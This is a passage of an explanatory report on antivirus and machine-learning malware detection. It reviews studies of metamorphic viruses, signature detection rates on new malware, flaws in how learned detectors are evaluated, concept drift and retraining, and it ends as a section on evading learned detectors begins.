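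The metamorphic viruses known by 2001 did little damage. ACG and the other DOS ones never became a significant problem for users, and neither did Apparition, an early one for Windows. Hybris, a worm (malware that spreads across networks by itself), had a metamorphic module, but its developers built it for testing and nobody had yet found the module in circulation. Zmist, which Ször and Ferrie called one of the most complex viruses ever written, inserted itself at a random place in the infected program, so it sometimes never ran.

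Ször and Ferrie didn't expect this to last. They thought metamorphic worms would cause serious trouble on company networks and named the evolution of metamorphic viruses among the great challenges of the decade. But a virus writer had little reason to take on such a difficult job while simpler changes were enough. Sobig, a worm widespread in the summer of 2003, went through versions A to F, each adding or changing small features.

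### Disguised copies of known viruses

Small changes to a known virus could hide it from commercial scanners. Christodorescu and Jha (2003), in *Static Analysis of Executables to Detect Malicious Patterns*, tested Norton, McAfee and Command on four known viruses, two of which had peaked in 1996 and 1998. All three scanners detected all four viruses in their original form. The researchers then disguised the viruses with simple changes that left their behaviour intact, and none of the scanners detected any of the disguised versions.

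Four viruses is a small sample, so the follow-up is more informative. Christodorescu and Jha (2004), in *Testing Malware Detectors*, generated between 31 and 5,592 variants of each of eight viruses and ran them through Norton, Sophos and McAfee. All three detected the originals. For four of the viruses, the scanners missed these shares of the variants:

| Virus | Norton | Sophos | McAfee |
|---|---|---|---|
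| Anna Kournikova | 12% | 12% | 75%* |
| Melissa | 87%* | 100%* | 5% |
| Lucky2 | 85% | 100%* | 53% |
| Yovp | 56% | 100%* | 38% |

The asterisks mark the five cases in which the scanner apparently used the virus's whole text as its signature. Christodorescu and Jha inferred this from the scanners' verdicts alone, so an attacker with a copy of the scanner could do the same. A signature that long almost never matches a harmless program, but nearly any change to the virus stops it from matching, and in those cases the scanners missed between 75% and 100% of the variants. Shorter signatures did better overall, but not reliably.

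Short signatures can cause false alarms. After the two researchers filled in a table in their paper with the signatures they had extracted, the antivirus program on one author's computer flagged the document as infected and quarantined it.

They called the state of the art "dismal", which seems fair for resistance to disguise. They didn't measure anything else, including false alarms. Because they had made the variants themselves, the figures don't show how much of the malware then in circulation got past these products.

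Christodorescu and Jha's 2003 work also included a prototype detector that analysed what a program's instructions do and ignored differences that have no effect. It caught every disguised version of the four viruses. In their slides for the same conference, *Static Analysis of Binaries for Malicious Code Detection* (2003), they reported no false alarms on the harmless programs they tried. But they had designed the detector with these kinds of disguise in mind, and they acknowledged that others would still defeat it. It was also very slow, and took about 16 minutes to analyse one harmless program of roughly 500 kilobytes. They suggested keeping a record of programs that had already passed, so that each would need the full analysis only once.

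The disguised viruses did the same harm as the originals, but the commercial scanners did badly because what the two had in common wasn't visible in the bytes they compared. Finding it took more computing time than most users would tolerate. Generic decryption had succeeded against far more elaborate viruses because those viruses had to restore an unchanged body before they could act, and a short simulation was usually enough to expose it.

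## How much new malware antivirus catches

Companies, universities and testing laboratories have tried to measure how well antivirus software detects the malware people actually encounter, and the detection rates they report range from under 5% to over 99%. Antivirus software has improved, but that explains only part of the range, because tests from 2025 and 2026 still differ by more than 20 percentage points. The results also depend heavily on the age of the malware, which samples the testers choose, and how much of the product they let run.

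### Half a million new files a day

*CloudAV*, by Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian, cites a Microsoft count of over 45,000 new malware variants in the second half of 2006, or roughly 250 a day. AV-TEST's *Heightened threat scenario* (2019) reports that the testing institute's database held over 900 million malicious programs.

AV-TEST's *Malware*, a page of running statistics, currently reports more than 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs a day. At that rate, it takes about half an hour for as many to appear as there were DOS viruses in Nachenberg's 1996 count. An older version of the page had the same figure, so it may be out of date, but it is similar to the antivirus company Kaspersky's. Kaspersky detected an average of 500,000 malicious files a day in 2025, 7% more than in 2024, according to The Daily Star's *Half a million malicious files detected per day in 2025*. These organisations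 count somewhat different things, so the growth rate is approximate.

They are also counting files, and a new file is rarely a new design. Botacin, Ceschin and colleagues, in *We Need to Talk About AntiViruses*, collected 8,916 malicious Windows programs that belonged to at most 39 families, or groups of related malware, which is more than 200 files per family on average. A scanner that recognises what a family's files have in common can catch them all with one rule. If it needs a separate signature for each file, someone has to capture that file first, and by then the attacker may be sending out the next one. AV-TEST notes that many samples are active for only a short time.

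Capturing files became harder when malware moved to the web. A worm attacks any computer it can reach, including researchers' decoys, but researchers have to find and visit a malicious web page. In April 2007, the best of several well-known scanners, using that day's signatures, flagged an average of about 70% of the suspicious programs that web pages had installed on a visiting computer. Some of those programs may have been harmless.

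Most of the half a million files never reach most people. Still, *Commercial Antivirus Software Effectiveness* (Sukwong, Kim and Hoe, 2011), which compared six products, observed that malware remained pervasive despite the widespread use of antivirus software. The Daily Star reports that 27% of users in Kaspersky's data encountered a threat from the web in the year to October 2025. That figure includes only threats Kaspersky recognised and counts encounters rather than infections, so it doesn't show how many computers the malware harmed.

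### Cyveillance's test and its critics

In 2010 the security company Cyveillance tested 13 popular antivirus products on new malware and retested them on the same samples for a month. Stevens reported in *Signature Based Anti-Virus Test Results* that the products detected an average of 18.9% of the malware on the first day and 61.7% after 30 days. Most of the improvement came by day 8, when the average had reached 45.7%. By day 22 it was 60.3%.

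Antivirus companies called the test hopelessly flawed, and The Register collected their objections in *Anti-virus defences even shakier than feared*. Luis Corrons of Panda Security, whose product was not tested, said the test covered only signatures, the oldest part of an antivirus product, and ignored behavioural detection and checks against the vendor's own servers. David Harley of ESET, whose product was tested, said 1,708 samples were far too few when laboratories received tens of thousands of malicious files a day. He added that Cyveillance had shown no sign of weighting the samples by how widespread they were.

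Harley's complaint about the number of samples is weak. A random sample of 1,708 is enough to estimate a rate near 19% to within about two percentage points, however many malicious files exist. The complaint about weighting is much stronger, because malware that attacks a million computers matters more than malware that attacks ten. Vendors probably see the widespread kinds first, and an unweighted count would then make the products look worse than they were for most users. Corrons was also right, since antivirus may still catch a program when it runs, even if the signatures miss it.

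But neither objection explains the delay. Cyveillance used the same method throughout, and the detection rate more than tripled in a month, so signatures for a large share of this malware arrived days or weeks late. Harley accepted that antivirus products miss a lot of malware and doubted only that Cyveillance could give so exact a figure. The testing laboratories also treated new malware separately. AV-Comparatives' *File Detection Test February 2010* (2010) left new and unknown malware to a second report, due some months later.

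Everyone in this argument had a commercial interest in it. Cyveillance, a security vendor, advised customers to add "supplemental malware block lists" to their antivirus software. Dark Reading's *Some AV Tools Detect Less Than Half of Active Malware Attacks* describes another Cyveillance test, in which six products each detected at most 55% of thousands of current attacks.

The lowest figure also comes from a security vendor. In Imperva's *Assessing the Effectiveness of Antivirus Solutions* (2012), a study of only about 80 samples done with students from the Technion in Israel, products initially detected less than 5% of new viruses, and some vendors took up to four weeks to catch up. Carbon Black, which sold a rival kind of protection, tested 43 antivirus products on 84 samples. According to HITB's *Study*, Carbon Black found that a product that still missed a sample six days after another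 firm first detected it would probably still miss it at 30 days. Harley objected to Carbon Black's method as well.

Cyveillance's larger test fits Carbon Black's finding, though. On day 8 the 13 products missed 54.3% of the malware, and after 30 days they still missed 38.3%, about 70% of the day 8 figure. Signatures tended to arrive either within the first week or so or not within the month.

### One engine or ten

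Oberheide and his colleagues at the University of Michigan had no antivirus product to sell, but they were promoting a design of their own. They proposed sending every new file on a network to a central service that would check it with many antivirus engines, the components that do the scanning. To test this, they scanned 7,220 malware samples, collected over a year, with ten engines whose signatures they had updated the day after collection ended. The table compares their results with Cyveillance's.

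| Age of the malware | Cyveillance, average of 13 products | CloudAV, average single engine | CloudAV, ten engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 18.9% | 52% | 88% |
| About 1 week | 45.7% | 59.6% | 94.4% |
| About 1 month | 61.7% | 63.1% | 95.0% |
| 3 months | not tested | 73.9% | 96.7% |
| 1 year | not tested | 82% | 98% |

The columns come from studies with different designs. Cyveillance followed the same malware as it aged, while the Michigan group compared newer samples with older ones on a single day. Each CloudAV row includes everything younger than the stated age, so the detection rate for malware exactly a month old was probably higher than the 63.1% in its row. The group's collection grew by about 20 samples a day on average, so the figures for the first day are very rough. Even so, detection rises with age in every column and never reaches 100%.

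A second engine helped a lot. Two engines caught an average of 77.6% of the samples up to a week old, and three caught 84.8%, but the other seven together added less than ten points. About 1 in 18 samples got past all ten engines, compared with the fewer than 1 in 8,000 that would have done so if the engines had missed samples independently. The engines tended to miss the same malware, as one would expect if attackers had tested it against popular products, or if all the vendors were waiting for someone to capture a copy.

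Combining engines also combines their false alarms. If each engine wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless files and their mistakes never overlapped, ten engines together would flag 1%, and these false alarms would far outnumber real alerts when malware is rare. During a trial of more than six months in the university's computer labs, several engines flagged a legitimate tool for running commands on other computers, and someone had to confirm that a known administrator was using it. The same trial caught a malicious program, apparently a serial-number generator for a computer game, that the antivirus software on a student's machine had missed.

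To measure delay directly, Oberheide and colleagues examined a year of McAfee's archived signature updates. The updates covered 5,147 of the 7,220 samples, on average about 48 days after someone first observed them. That average is for one company and excludes the other 2,073 samples (29%), so the typical delay was longer. The paper's summary nonetheless presents 48 days as the time an antivirus engine takes to detect a new threat.

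Late signatures were still useful to the central service because it kept a copy of every file and a record of which computers had run it. When a new signature arrived, the service could search the old files and show administrators which machines to clean. Administrators can't rely on ordinary antivirus software on an infected machine for this, since the malware may have switched it off.

### Detections that disappear

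The table suggests that once antivirus software recognises a piece of malware, it keeps recognising it. Botacin and colleagues checked this by scanning the same files every day for 30 days with VirusTotal, an online service that runs submitted files through antivirus engines from dozens of vendors. They collected their samples between August 2017 and December 2018.

For more than half of the Windows programs, at least one engine that had detected the program stopped detecting it at some point during the month. Every engine had such lapses. In the worldwide collection, 4% of the samples stopped being detectable between day 11 and day 12. Vendors constantly add and withdraw signatures and adjust their *heuristics* (rules of thumb for spotting suspicious files), and a change that catches one program can let another through. Over 90% of the affected samples later returned to their earlier level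 of detection or exceeded it. But an attacker can succeed during a temporary lapse, and a test that scans each file only once would not reveal these lapses.

Their results on delay need more caution. They report that engines detected less than half of the samples on the day of collection and reached 100% only on day 29. However, this measurement excluded malware that no engine detected at the end of the month, so the detection rate had to finish at 100%.

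In another comparison, Botacin and colleagues found that detection rates changed by up to 10% between the first scan and the last. This is hard to reconcile with a rise from detecting under half of the malware to detecting all of it. The smaller change is safer to rely on because it doesn't depend on leaving out the malware that nobody caught.

### New to whom?

The choice of samples can change a measured detection rate as much as a month's delay can. When Botacin and colleagues used only standard program files and took equal numbers from each malware family, average detection on Windows, Linux and Android was at least 98%. When they broke Windows malware down by file type, detection was not much above 65% for any type, and it was lower for scripts than for ordinary programs. The engines also detected a smaller share of the Brazilian samples, three quarters of which targeted bank customers,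 than of the worldwide ones, so a product's worldwide average could overstate how well it detects malware in Brazil.

Detection rates also depend on what counts as "new" malware. In *Comparing Detection Capabilities of AntiVirus Products*, Algaith, Gashi and colleagues (2016) put decoy computers on the internet in late 2013 and collected 3,605 samples in a month. Nine antivirus products detected between 94.6% and 99.9% of them at the first inspection. Imperva had reported a figure of under 5% barely a year earlier, and antivirus software can't have improved that much in between.

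The likely explanation is that the malware was new only to the decoys. The decoys imitated common internet services with known flaws, so they attracted programs that attack every computer they can find. Such malware may circulate for years. Vendors run their own decoys and probably had signatures for most of it long before it reached these ones.

Algaith and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether studies that use VirusTotal might understate detection, since critics often point out that its engines are cut-down versions of the products people install. They sent the same samples to both versions. For seven of the nine vendors, the VirusTotal version did slightly better than the full product. However, they recorded only whether a product detected the files they sent, so the results may not reflect features that act when malware runs. Corrons's objection to Cyveillance would apply here too.

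### The scores in 2026

AV-Comparatives now tests each stage separately, which makes its results much easier to interpret. For AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026), the laboratory assembled 10,000 samples of recent, widespread malware and grouped similar variants so that no single kind would dominate. It tested 20 consumer products on Windows 11, as follows:

1. Each product scanned the samples without an internet connection.
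2. It scanned them again with a connection, so that it could consult the vendor's servers.
3. The testers ran every sample that no scan had detected. If the product failed to prevent or undo all of the malware's changes within a set time, they counted a miss.

They also scanned and ran harmless files to check for false alarms. The table shows the average result and the results for five of the products.

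| Product | Offline scan | Online scan | Whole product | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 20 | 91.2% | 96.8% | 99.79% | 14 |
| F-Secure | 98.6% | 99.1% | 99.98% | 19 |
| Kaspersky | 92.1% | 97.8% | 99.97% | 2 |
| Microsoft | 89.2% | 98.1% | 99.93% | 3 |
| Panda | 56.1% | 88.2% | 99.17% | 54 |
| Trend Micro | 85.6% | 93.4% | 99.09% | 8 |

The results support Corrons's point, most clearly for the product of his own company, Panda. Its offline scanner alone missed 44% of this malware, but the full product missed less than 1%. On average, the products stopped over 90% of the malware that their online scans had missed.

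The internet connection also makes it harder for attackers to test malware in private, because the vendor can keep some detection rules on its servers instead of shipping them all with the product. According to AV-Comparatives, this prevents malware authors from adapting quickly to new rules. "Prevents" may be too strong, since an attacker can still buy the product and test malware against it, but the vendor now has some chance of noticing. Protection gets worse, however, when the connection fails.

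The number of missed samples varies widely between products, even though their whole-product scores all look similar. F-Secure missed 2 of the 10,000 samples and Trend Micro missed 91. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 3,500 tries for an even chance of getting past a product with F-Secure's miss rate, and 76 with Trend Micro's.

F-Secure's score came with 19 false alarms, however, which kept it from getting the top award. Kaspersky missed one more sample but raised only two false alarms. AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test* (2026) describes a high malware score as "effortless" for a vendor that doesn't mind false alarms. The main report doesn't give the number of harmless files, so readers can't work out a false alarm rate, let alone the precision on an ordinary computer. They can't work out that precision from a test's mix of files either, because tests can contain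 a much larger share of malware than an ordinary computer does. In *Beyond the Hype*, a test of four commercial detectors, 72% of the files were malicious.

These scores are for malware that was at least a month old. AV-Comparatives stopped collecting samples at the beginning of February and ran the test at the beginning of March, so vendors had about four weeks to deal with even the newest samples. On the other hand, the laboratory made the test slightly harder by starting with a few extra samples and then removing some that every product detected. Some vendors also asked it to test their free product instead of their full security suite.

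Similar products scored much lower in tests by a Korean university group. KAIST CSRC's *Is Antivirus Software Actually Getting Better* (2026) tested nine consumer products every quarter from the third quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025. The group drew samples at random from malware collected over three months, without favouring widespread kinds. Products detected about 50% of the samples on download in 2024 and over 70% in 2025. The rate was around 90% for program files and ransomware (malware that locks the victim's files and demands payment), but stayed near 50% for malicious documents.

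The two tests differ most on how well products detect malware when it runs. AV-Comparatives found that products then caught most of what their scanners had missed, whereas KAIST CSRC found detection rates less than half those on download, with some products at times in the 10% range. The researchers suspected that vendors had made behavioural detection cautious to avoid false alarms. Part of the gap may also come from the test itself. One product initially detected no downloads because, as the researchers later discovered, it checked only files that reached the Downloads folder through Windows' own file manager. They left that result out, but automated tests can easily contain other problems of this kind.

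KAIST's trend is more informative than its absolute figures, because the group kept the conditions the same from quarter to quarter. Detection on download seems to have improved in 2025. AV-Comparatives' average is probably the better guide to how often antivirus catches the common malware an ordinary user will meet, while KAIST's is probably better for an arbitrary malicious file, especially a document.

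The closest current measurement of first contact with new malware comes from AV-TEST, which exposes complete products to fresh attacks from websites and emails. AV-TEST's *Total Protection 1.37* (2026), the result sheet for a McAfee product that stopped all 224 such attacks in May and June 2026, reports an industry average of 99.9%. Results on larger collections were about as good. AV-TEST's *The best security solutions for Windows 11* (2026) reports that 8 of 14 home products detected every one of more than 12,000 samples in March and April. In the same two months, AV-TEST tested 16 business products on nearly 25,000 samples, and Selinger's *16 security solutions for Windows 11 clients in companies* (2026) calls those results impressive too.

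A score of 99.9% on fresh attacks is far higher than Cyveillance's 18.9%. Complete products now have several chances to stop an attack, and they can check a file with the vendor's servers even if it first appeared within the past hour. It is impossible to tell how much of the difference is real progress, because nobody has repeated the 2010 test with the same method. KAIST's figures suggest that the choice of samples still accounts for a good part of it.

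The test of fresh attacks is also small, so a product that stops all 224 could still miss up to about 1.3% of attacks of that kind. AV-Comparatives ran a similar test with 200 live web threats in February and March 2026, and warned that a perfect score means only that a product blocked all of the "widespread malicious samples" in the test (AV-Comparatives, 2026). A laboratory can test only malware that it has found. If an attacker writes a program for a single victim and first checks it against that victim's antivirus software, laboratories are unlikely to have a copy on the day it is used, and none of these scores cover it.

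## Detectors that learn from examples, and how they age

A signature works only on malware that someone has already captured, so a program written for a single victim may never have one. A *learned detector* gets its rule from machine learning on labelled examples, so it can flag a new program that resembles known malware in ways no analyst has written down.

### From labelled programs to a verdict

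Building a learned detector takes four steps:

1. Collect programs and label each one as malicious or harmless.
2. Turn each program into a list of measurable *features*, such as its size, the text inside it or the system functions it calls.
3. Fit a model, which is a formula that turns the features into a score, so that the malicious examples score high and the harmless ones low.
4. Choose a threshold and flag every program that scores above it.

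In *Data Mining Methods for Detection of New Malicious Executables* (2001), Schultz, Eskin and colleagues built detectors from 3,265 malicious programs and 1,001 harmless ones. One of their models, *naive Bayes*, treated each piece of readable text in a program as a feature. In their example, 45 of the 47 occurrences of the word "windows" were in harmless programs. Another string appeared 11 times, always in malware. They counted that as 11 out of 12 so that no single string could settle the verdict alone.

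Naive Bayes multiplies such fractions together. For a program that contains both strings, the result favours harmless by about 2 to 1 (45 × 1 against 2 × 11). But the formula also multiplies by each class's share of the training programs, and about three quarters of these were malicious, so the final result favours malicious by about 1.6 to 1. The mix of files in the training collection can therefore decide a borderline case.

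Their most sensitive model, which used byte sequences instead of text, detected 97.76% of the malware held back from training. A signature scanner they built for comparison detected 33.75%. The scanner raised no false alarms, but the model flagged 6.01% of harmless programs. If one file in 10,000 is malicious, the model would raise more than 600 false alarms for every real detection. With a stricter threshold, its false alarm rate fell to 0.39% and its detection rate to 65.62%, still almost twice the scanner's.

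For years afterwards, most researchers worked with private or very small collections, so nobody could compare their detectors fairly. *EMBER* (2018) supplied a public collection of features extracted from 1.1 million Windows files. A standard model built from decision trees did better on these files than a neural network that read their raw bytes.

The latest version, *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), is much larger, with 3.2 million files collected over 64 weeks. It describes each Windows program with 2,568 numbers, including how often each byte value occurs, whether the file has a valid-looking digital signature, and which of 76 telling text patterns it contains. The labels come from about 70 antivirus products. A file counts as malicious if at least five unrelated products flag it, and as harmless if none does in a scan at least 30 days after it first appeared. The team discarded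 everything in between.

A decision-tree model trained on the first 52 weeks of data and tested on the last 12 detected 94.5% of the malware at a false alarm rate of 1%. That is a good result for an untuned model, but 12 of the 6,787 malware families supplied 34% of the malicious files, so a detector can score well by recognising new members of a few big families.

The model did worse on two harder tests. One used 2,709 files from 75 families absent from the training data, and the other used 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product had missed at first. On a measure that summarises precision across all thresholds, where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.997 on the ordinary test, 0.90 on the new families and 0.57 on the files every product had missed.

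Part of that fall comes from the base rate, since half the files in the ordinary test were malicious, compared with about 1% and 2% in the harder tests. A fairer comparison, which doesn't depend on the proportion of malicious files, is how often a randomly chosen malicious file scores lower than a randomly chosen harmless one. That happened about 0.3% of the time in the ordinary test and 4.6% of the time, or about 15 times as often, with the malware that the existing products had all missed. So the model had more trouble with the malware that a new kind of detector would be most useful for catching.

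### Commercial tools on files nobody had seen

For *Beyond the Hype*, researchers led by Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested whether commercial detectors lived up to the promise. They ran 3,536 files through four of them, one that used signatures and three that used machine learning. Two ran on the user's computer (the "host") and two examined files as they crossed the network. The malware included 403 programs that the team had made for the test and kept off the internet, so no vendor could have had a copy.

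The first four columns below give the results. The last column gives the calculated precision if 1.16% of files were malicious, the share the researchers considered realistic.

| Detector | All malware detected | New programs detected | False alarm rate | Precision in the test | Precision at 1.16% malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures, host | 34% | 3.5% | 0% | 100% | no false alarms seen |
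| Learned, host | 34% | 49% | 3.0% | 97% | about 12% |
| Learned, network, static | 55% | 40% | 6.4% | 96% | about 9% |
| Learned, network, behavioural | 54% | 55% | 0.7% | 99.5% | about 47% |

The signatures caught only 14 of the 403 new programs, and the learned detectors caught more than ten times as many. This is the clearest evidence that learning helps detect programs that haven't been seen before. The learned detectors still missed roughly half of the new programs, and all four detectors together missed 37%.

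Precision was nearly perfect in the test in large part because so many of the samples were malware. At a realistic share of malware, most alerts from each learned detector would be false. The true figures are probably somewhat better than those in the last column, since the team deliberately included harmless programs known to confuse detectors.

The low totals in the first column also partly reflect the mix of files tested. The learned host detector examined only programs, so it caught none of the malicious documents or Java files. It caught about 70% of the malicious programs, while signatures caught 27%. Every detector missed all 199 *polyglots*, files that are valid as two file types at once. A test with fewer polyglots would have produced higher scores for every detector.

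None of the four detectors could consult its vendor's servers. Such cloud lookups help a lot in AV-Comparatives' tests, so a current product should do better. In a follow-up test, the behavioural detector took a median of 4.3 minutes to raise an alert, while the static network detector took under a second. When the researchers added up the costs of false alarms, delays and missed attacks, signatures were the cheapest single choice under their basic assumptions. Learned detectors were cheaper only if more than a couple of percent of malware was of the difficult kinds and did far more damage than the rest.

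### How test scores became inflated

Academic papers had led people to expect much more. By 2018 some detectors of Android malware had reported F1 scores as high as 0.99. F1 combines precision and the detection rate into a single figure:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) retested two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. It concluded that two mistakes had inflated the published scores, and that the researchers' own earlier work had the same problem.

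One mistake concerns time. Researchers usually shuffled their whole collection and trained on a random part of it, so the detector learned from some malware that was newer than the malware in the test. Shuffling also puts a relative of nearly every test program into the training data, whereas in real use new families keep arriving. The other mistake concerns the share of malware. Estimates for Android range from 6% to about 19% of apps, but some tests used collections that were mostly malware. These are the F1 scores under different conditions:

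| Training and test data | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled dates, 10% malware | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015–16, 10% malware | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015–16, 90% malware | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Only the middle row is realistic. The bottom row uses equally strict dates, but its unrealistic share of malware completely hides the problem. A detector that flagged every app would score 0.95 there.

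Pendlebury and colleagues proposed a corrected measure, *area under time* (AUT). The training files must all be older than the test files, the harmless and malicious test files must come from the same months, and the share of malware must be realistic. The tester then scores each month separately and averages the results:

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × the sum, for k from 1 to N − 1, of (f(k) + f(k+1)) / 2

Here f(k) is the score in month k and N is the number of months, so a detector with a perfect score every month gets 1. Over 24 months DREBIN scored 0.58, MaMaDroid 0.32 and a third detector, based on deep learning, 0.64. MaMaDroid did worst, although it had the best published score of the three. The average doesn't show that DREBIN beat the deep-learning detector in the first few months, so a company that retrains often might still prefer DREBIN.

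Mistakes like these were common. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) checked 30 papers from the field's top conferences for ten pitfalls and found at least three in every paper. In 90% of the papers, the data did not properly represent the real problem, and in 73%, the detector had learned at least partly from information it would not have in practice. Of the 135 authors contacted, 49 replied, and all of them agreed that their paper might have at least one of the problems.

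Arp and colleagues also showed that a detector can learn the wrong distinction. In a popular collection of Android apps, most of the harmless ones come from Google's store and most of the widely detected malicious ones from Chinese stores. They trained DREBIN on such a mixture, and it detected 96% of the malware. When both kinds came from Google's store, it detected 85%. One of the five features it relied on most to recognise harmless apps was the address of Google's store, so it had partly learned to tell where an app came from. Its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because most of the apps were harmless in both tests.

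Newer work is more careful but still has the problem. Joyce and colleagues correctly split EMBER2024 by date, but they discarded the files on which antivirus products disagreed. Arp and colleagues advise against doing this for test data because a real detector has to judge those files too. Joyce and colleagues also collected each file's label at least 90 days after the file appeared, which for the newest training files was after the 12-week test period had ended. A company training a detector on the last day of the training period would have had to use rougher labels.

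### From the sandbox to real computers

Behavioural detectors have a further problem, because researchers usually train and test them on recordings of programs running in a sandbox. Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, obtained an antivirus company's recordings from customers' computers in over 100 countries, made in the first half of 2018. They compared three published kinds of detector, always at a false alarm rate of 1%. These are the best results:

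| Training recordings | Test recordings | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | about 95% |
| Sandbox | Real computers | about 17% |
| Real computers | Real computers | about 49% |

Detection fell from 95% to 17% for two main reasons. First, a behavioural detector is the last layer of an antivirus product, so it examines only the files that earlier layers couldn't classify. When the researchers adjusted the sandbox test to contain that harder mix, detection dropped to about 60%. Second, most of the remaining drop came from moving from sandboxes to customers' computers. A program does different things on different computers, and much malware stops early when it detects a sandbox. Detectors trained in sandboxes had learned that a very short recording suggests malware, which isn't true on a customer's computer.

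Kaya and colleagues tried to train the detectors to ignore such differences. That raised the figures only slightly, from 17% to 22% and from 49% to 52%. Collecting recordings from real computers helped far more, but only companies with many customers can do it.

The 17% and 49% figures apply only to the leftovers, all of which the company's product had failed to stop at the time, so they aren't the share of all malware that antivirus products catch. They also rest on only about 900 malicious programs. The researchers chose the best versions of each detector using the test data, so the real rates may be even lower. In KAIST CSRC's later tests of whole products, detection was also much weaker once malware was running.

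### Why detectors age

Even a detector whose accuracy was measured fairly at release becomes less accurate as new malware comes to differ from its training data. This decline is called *concept drift*. Attackers cause much of it by changing their programs, and *Trident* (2026) notes that malware developers often submit early versions to public scanning services. Harmless software also changes as developers adopt new tools and new versions of Android appear.

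The longest measurement comes from Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, who gathered about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025. They trained four kinds of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014 and never updated them. The best one aged like this:

| Test apps from | F1 | Malware missed | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | 0.97 | 2% | 2.7% |
| 2016–17 | 0.59 | 51% | 1.9% |
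| 2018–25 | 0.47 | 64% | 1.3% |

The results varied a lot from year to year, so the decline wasn't smooth. Notably, the false alarm rate fell. An ageing detector raises fewer alerts, so it may even seem to be improving to someone who sees only those alerts and not the malware it has started to miss. DREBIN and MaMaDroid aged in a similar way in Pendlebury and colleagues' tests, with an average precision of at least 0.75 over the two years but average detection rates of 48% and 20%.

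Recent Windows detectors have declined much less over shorter periods. *AsmRAG* (2026) tested detectors on files that first appeared between June 2023 and December 2024, all newer than the training data. Over those 18 months, the F1 score of an EMBER-type detector fell from 0.948 to 0.905. The score of a new detector, which uses a language model to compare what pieces of code do, fell only from 0.968 to 0.951. Joyce and colleagues also saw little sign of ageing in the first 12 weeks.

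These results come from different collections and cover both Android and Windows malware, which differ, so they shouldn't be joined into one curve. But they suggest that a detector a few months old is still useful against ordinary malware, while one that hasn't been updated for several years is close to useless. Against malware from new families, a detector can become less effective from the first day, as the harder EMBER2024 test showed.

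### Retraining and the wait for labels

The usual remedy is to keep retraining the detector on recent files. Those files need labels, and reliable labels take expert time. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 files a day by hand.

To save labour, a company can have its experts label only the files about which the detector is least certain. Pendlebury and colleagues tried this with monthly retraining over two years. The working days in this table assume 80 labels a day:

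| Apps labelled | Working days | DREBIN's AUT | MaMaDroid's AUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 709 (1%) | 9 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 3,589 (5%) | 45 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 71,988 (all) | 900 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

The first few labels are by far the most valuable. Nine days of labelling gave DREBIN more than half of the improvement that 900 days would have given. That is encouraging for defenders, but labelling even 1% of Kaspersky's daily half a million malicious files by hand would occupy more than 60 average companies.

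Even retraining on everything didn't bring either detector back to its score on shuffled data, because each month's new malware always appears after the last retraining. *TESSERACT* (2024), the extended version of the same work, also warns that classifiers may not stay consistent over time even with retraining.

The experiment also assumed that correct labels were available every month, which is optimistic. Antivirus verdicts are free and arrive faster than expert labels, but Pendlebury and colleagues cite a finding that they take about a year to settle. A company can train on fresh labels, some of which are wrong, or wait for better ones while the detector ages. *SEED* (2026) adds that a detector can lose some of its ability to recognise old malware when it learns new malware, which matters because old families do come back.

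Researchers are trying to reduce the work of keeping detectors up to date. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) explores retraining only when a separate test finds that incoming files have changed, instead of on a fixed schedule. *LFreeDA* (2025) aims to adapt a detector each month without new labels. Labeling is the largest part of the work, but without new labels a company would lose its means of checking whether the detector has learned a mistake.

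Learning has still left defenders better off when they first meet a new malicious program. Catching about half of a set of brand-new programs is far better than catching 3.5%, and one round of retraining can cover thousands of variants that would once have needed separate signatures. But defenders have to keep retraining, because a learned detector becomes less accurate over time even if its owner makes no mistakes, whereas a signature keeps matching the file it was written for.

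The new detectors also still depend on someone catching malware by other means. In EMBER2024, as in most such collections, a file counts as harmless if no antivirus product flags it. If an attacker's program stays hidden for long enough, it enters the next round of training as an example of safe software.

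## Malware altered to deceive learned detectors

Concept drift makes a learned detector less accurate even when nobody is trying to defeat it. Attackers can also target a detector by altering a malicious program until the detector labels it benign, while keeping the program working. This is called *evasion*, and the *evasion rate* is the share of altered malicious programs that the detector misses.

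### Why a learned detector can be deceived

A learned detector relies on features that distinguished malware from harmless software in its training data, and some of those features have nothing to do with the harm. Hoffman (2021), in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. That worked on the training photographs, but anyone could fool the classifier by adding a snow-like pattern to a picture of a husky. The Android detector that partly recognised harmless apps by the address of Google's store had learned a similar shortcut. An attacker can change features like these without touching the code that does the damage.

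Developers can't easily find and remove such shortcuts. People often can't see the patterns a model has learned, and there are far too many possible inputs to test. The shortcuts also improve the model's predictions on ordinary files, so nothing looks wrong until someone exploits one.

Researchers first found this weakness in image classifiers. Malware is harder to alter than an image because changing a few bytes can stop a program from running, while an image is still valid after small changes to its pixels. Most detectors also classify a program using a list of numbers computed from it, and this computation can't be reversed. An attacker may work out which numbers would get past the detector and still have no way to build a working program that produces them.

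Attackers can make larger changes to malware than to images. A doctored picture usually has to look genuine to a person, so the change must be small. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) point out in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that nobody looks at the bytes of a program, so the attacker can make changes of any size as long as the malware still works. Many defences borrowed from image research protect only against small changes.

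### What attackers have achieved

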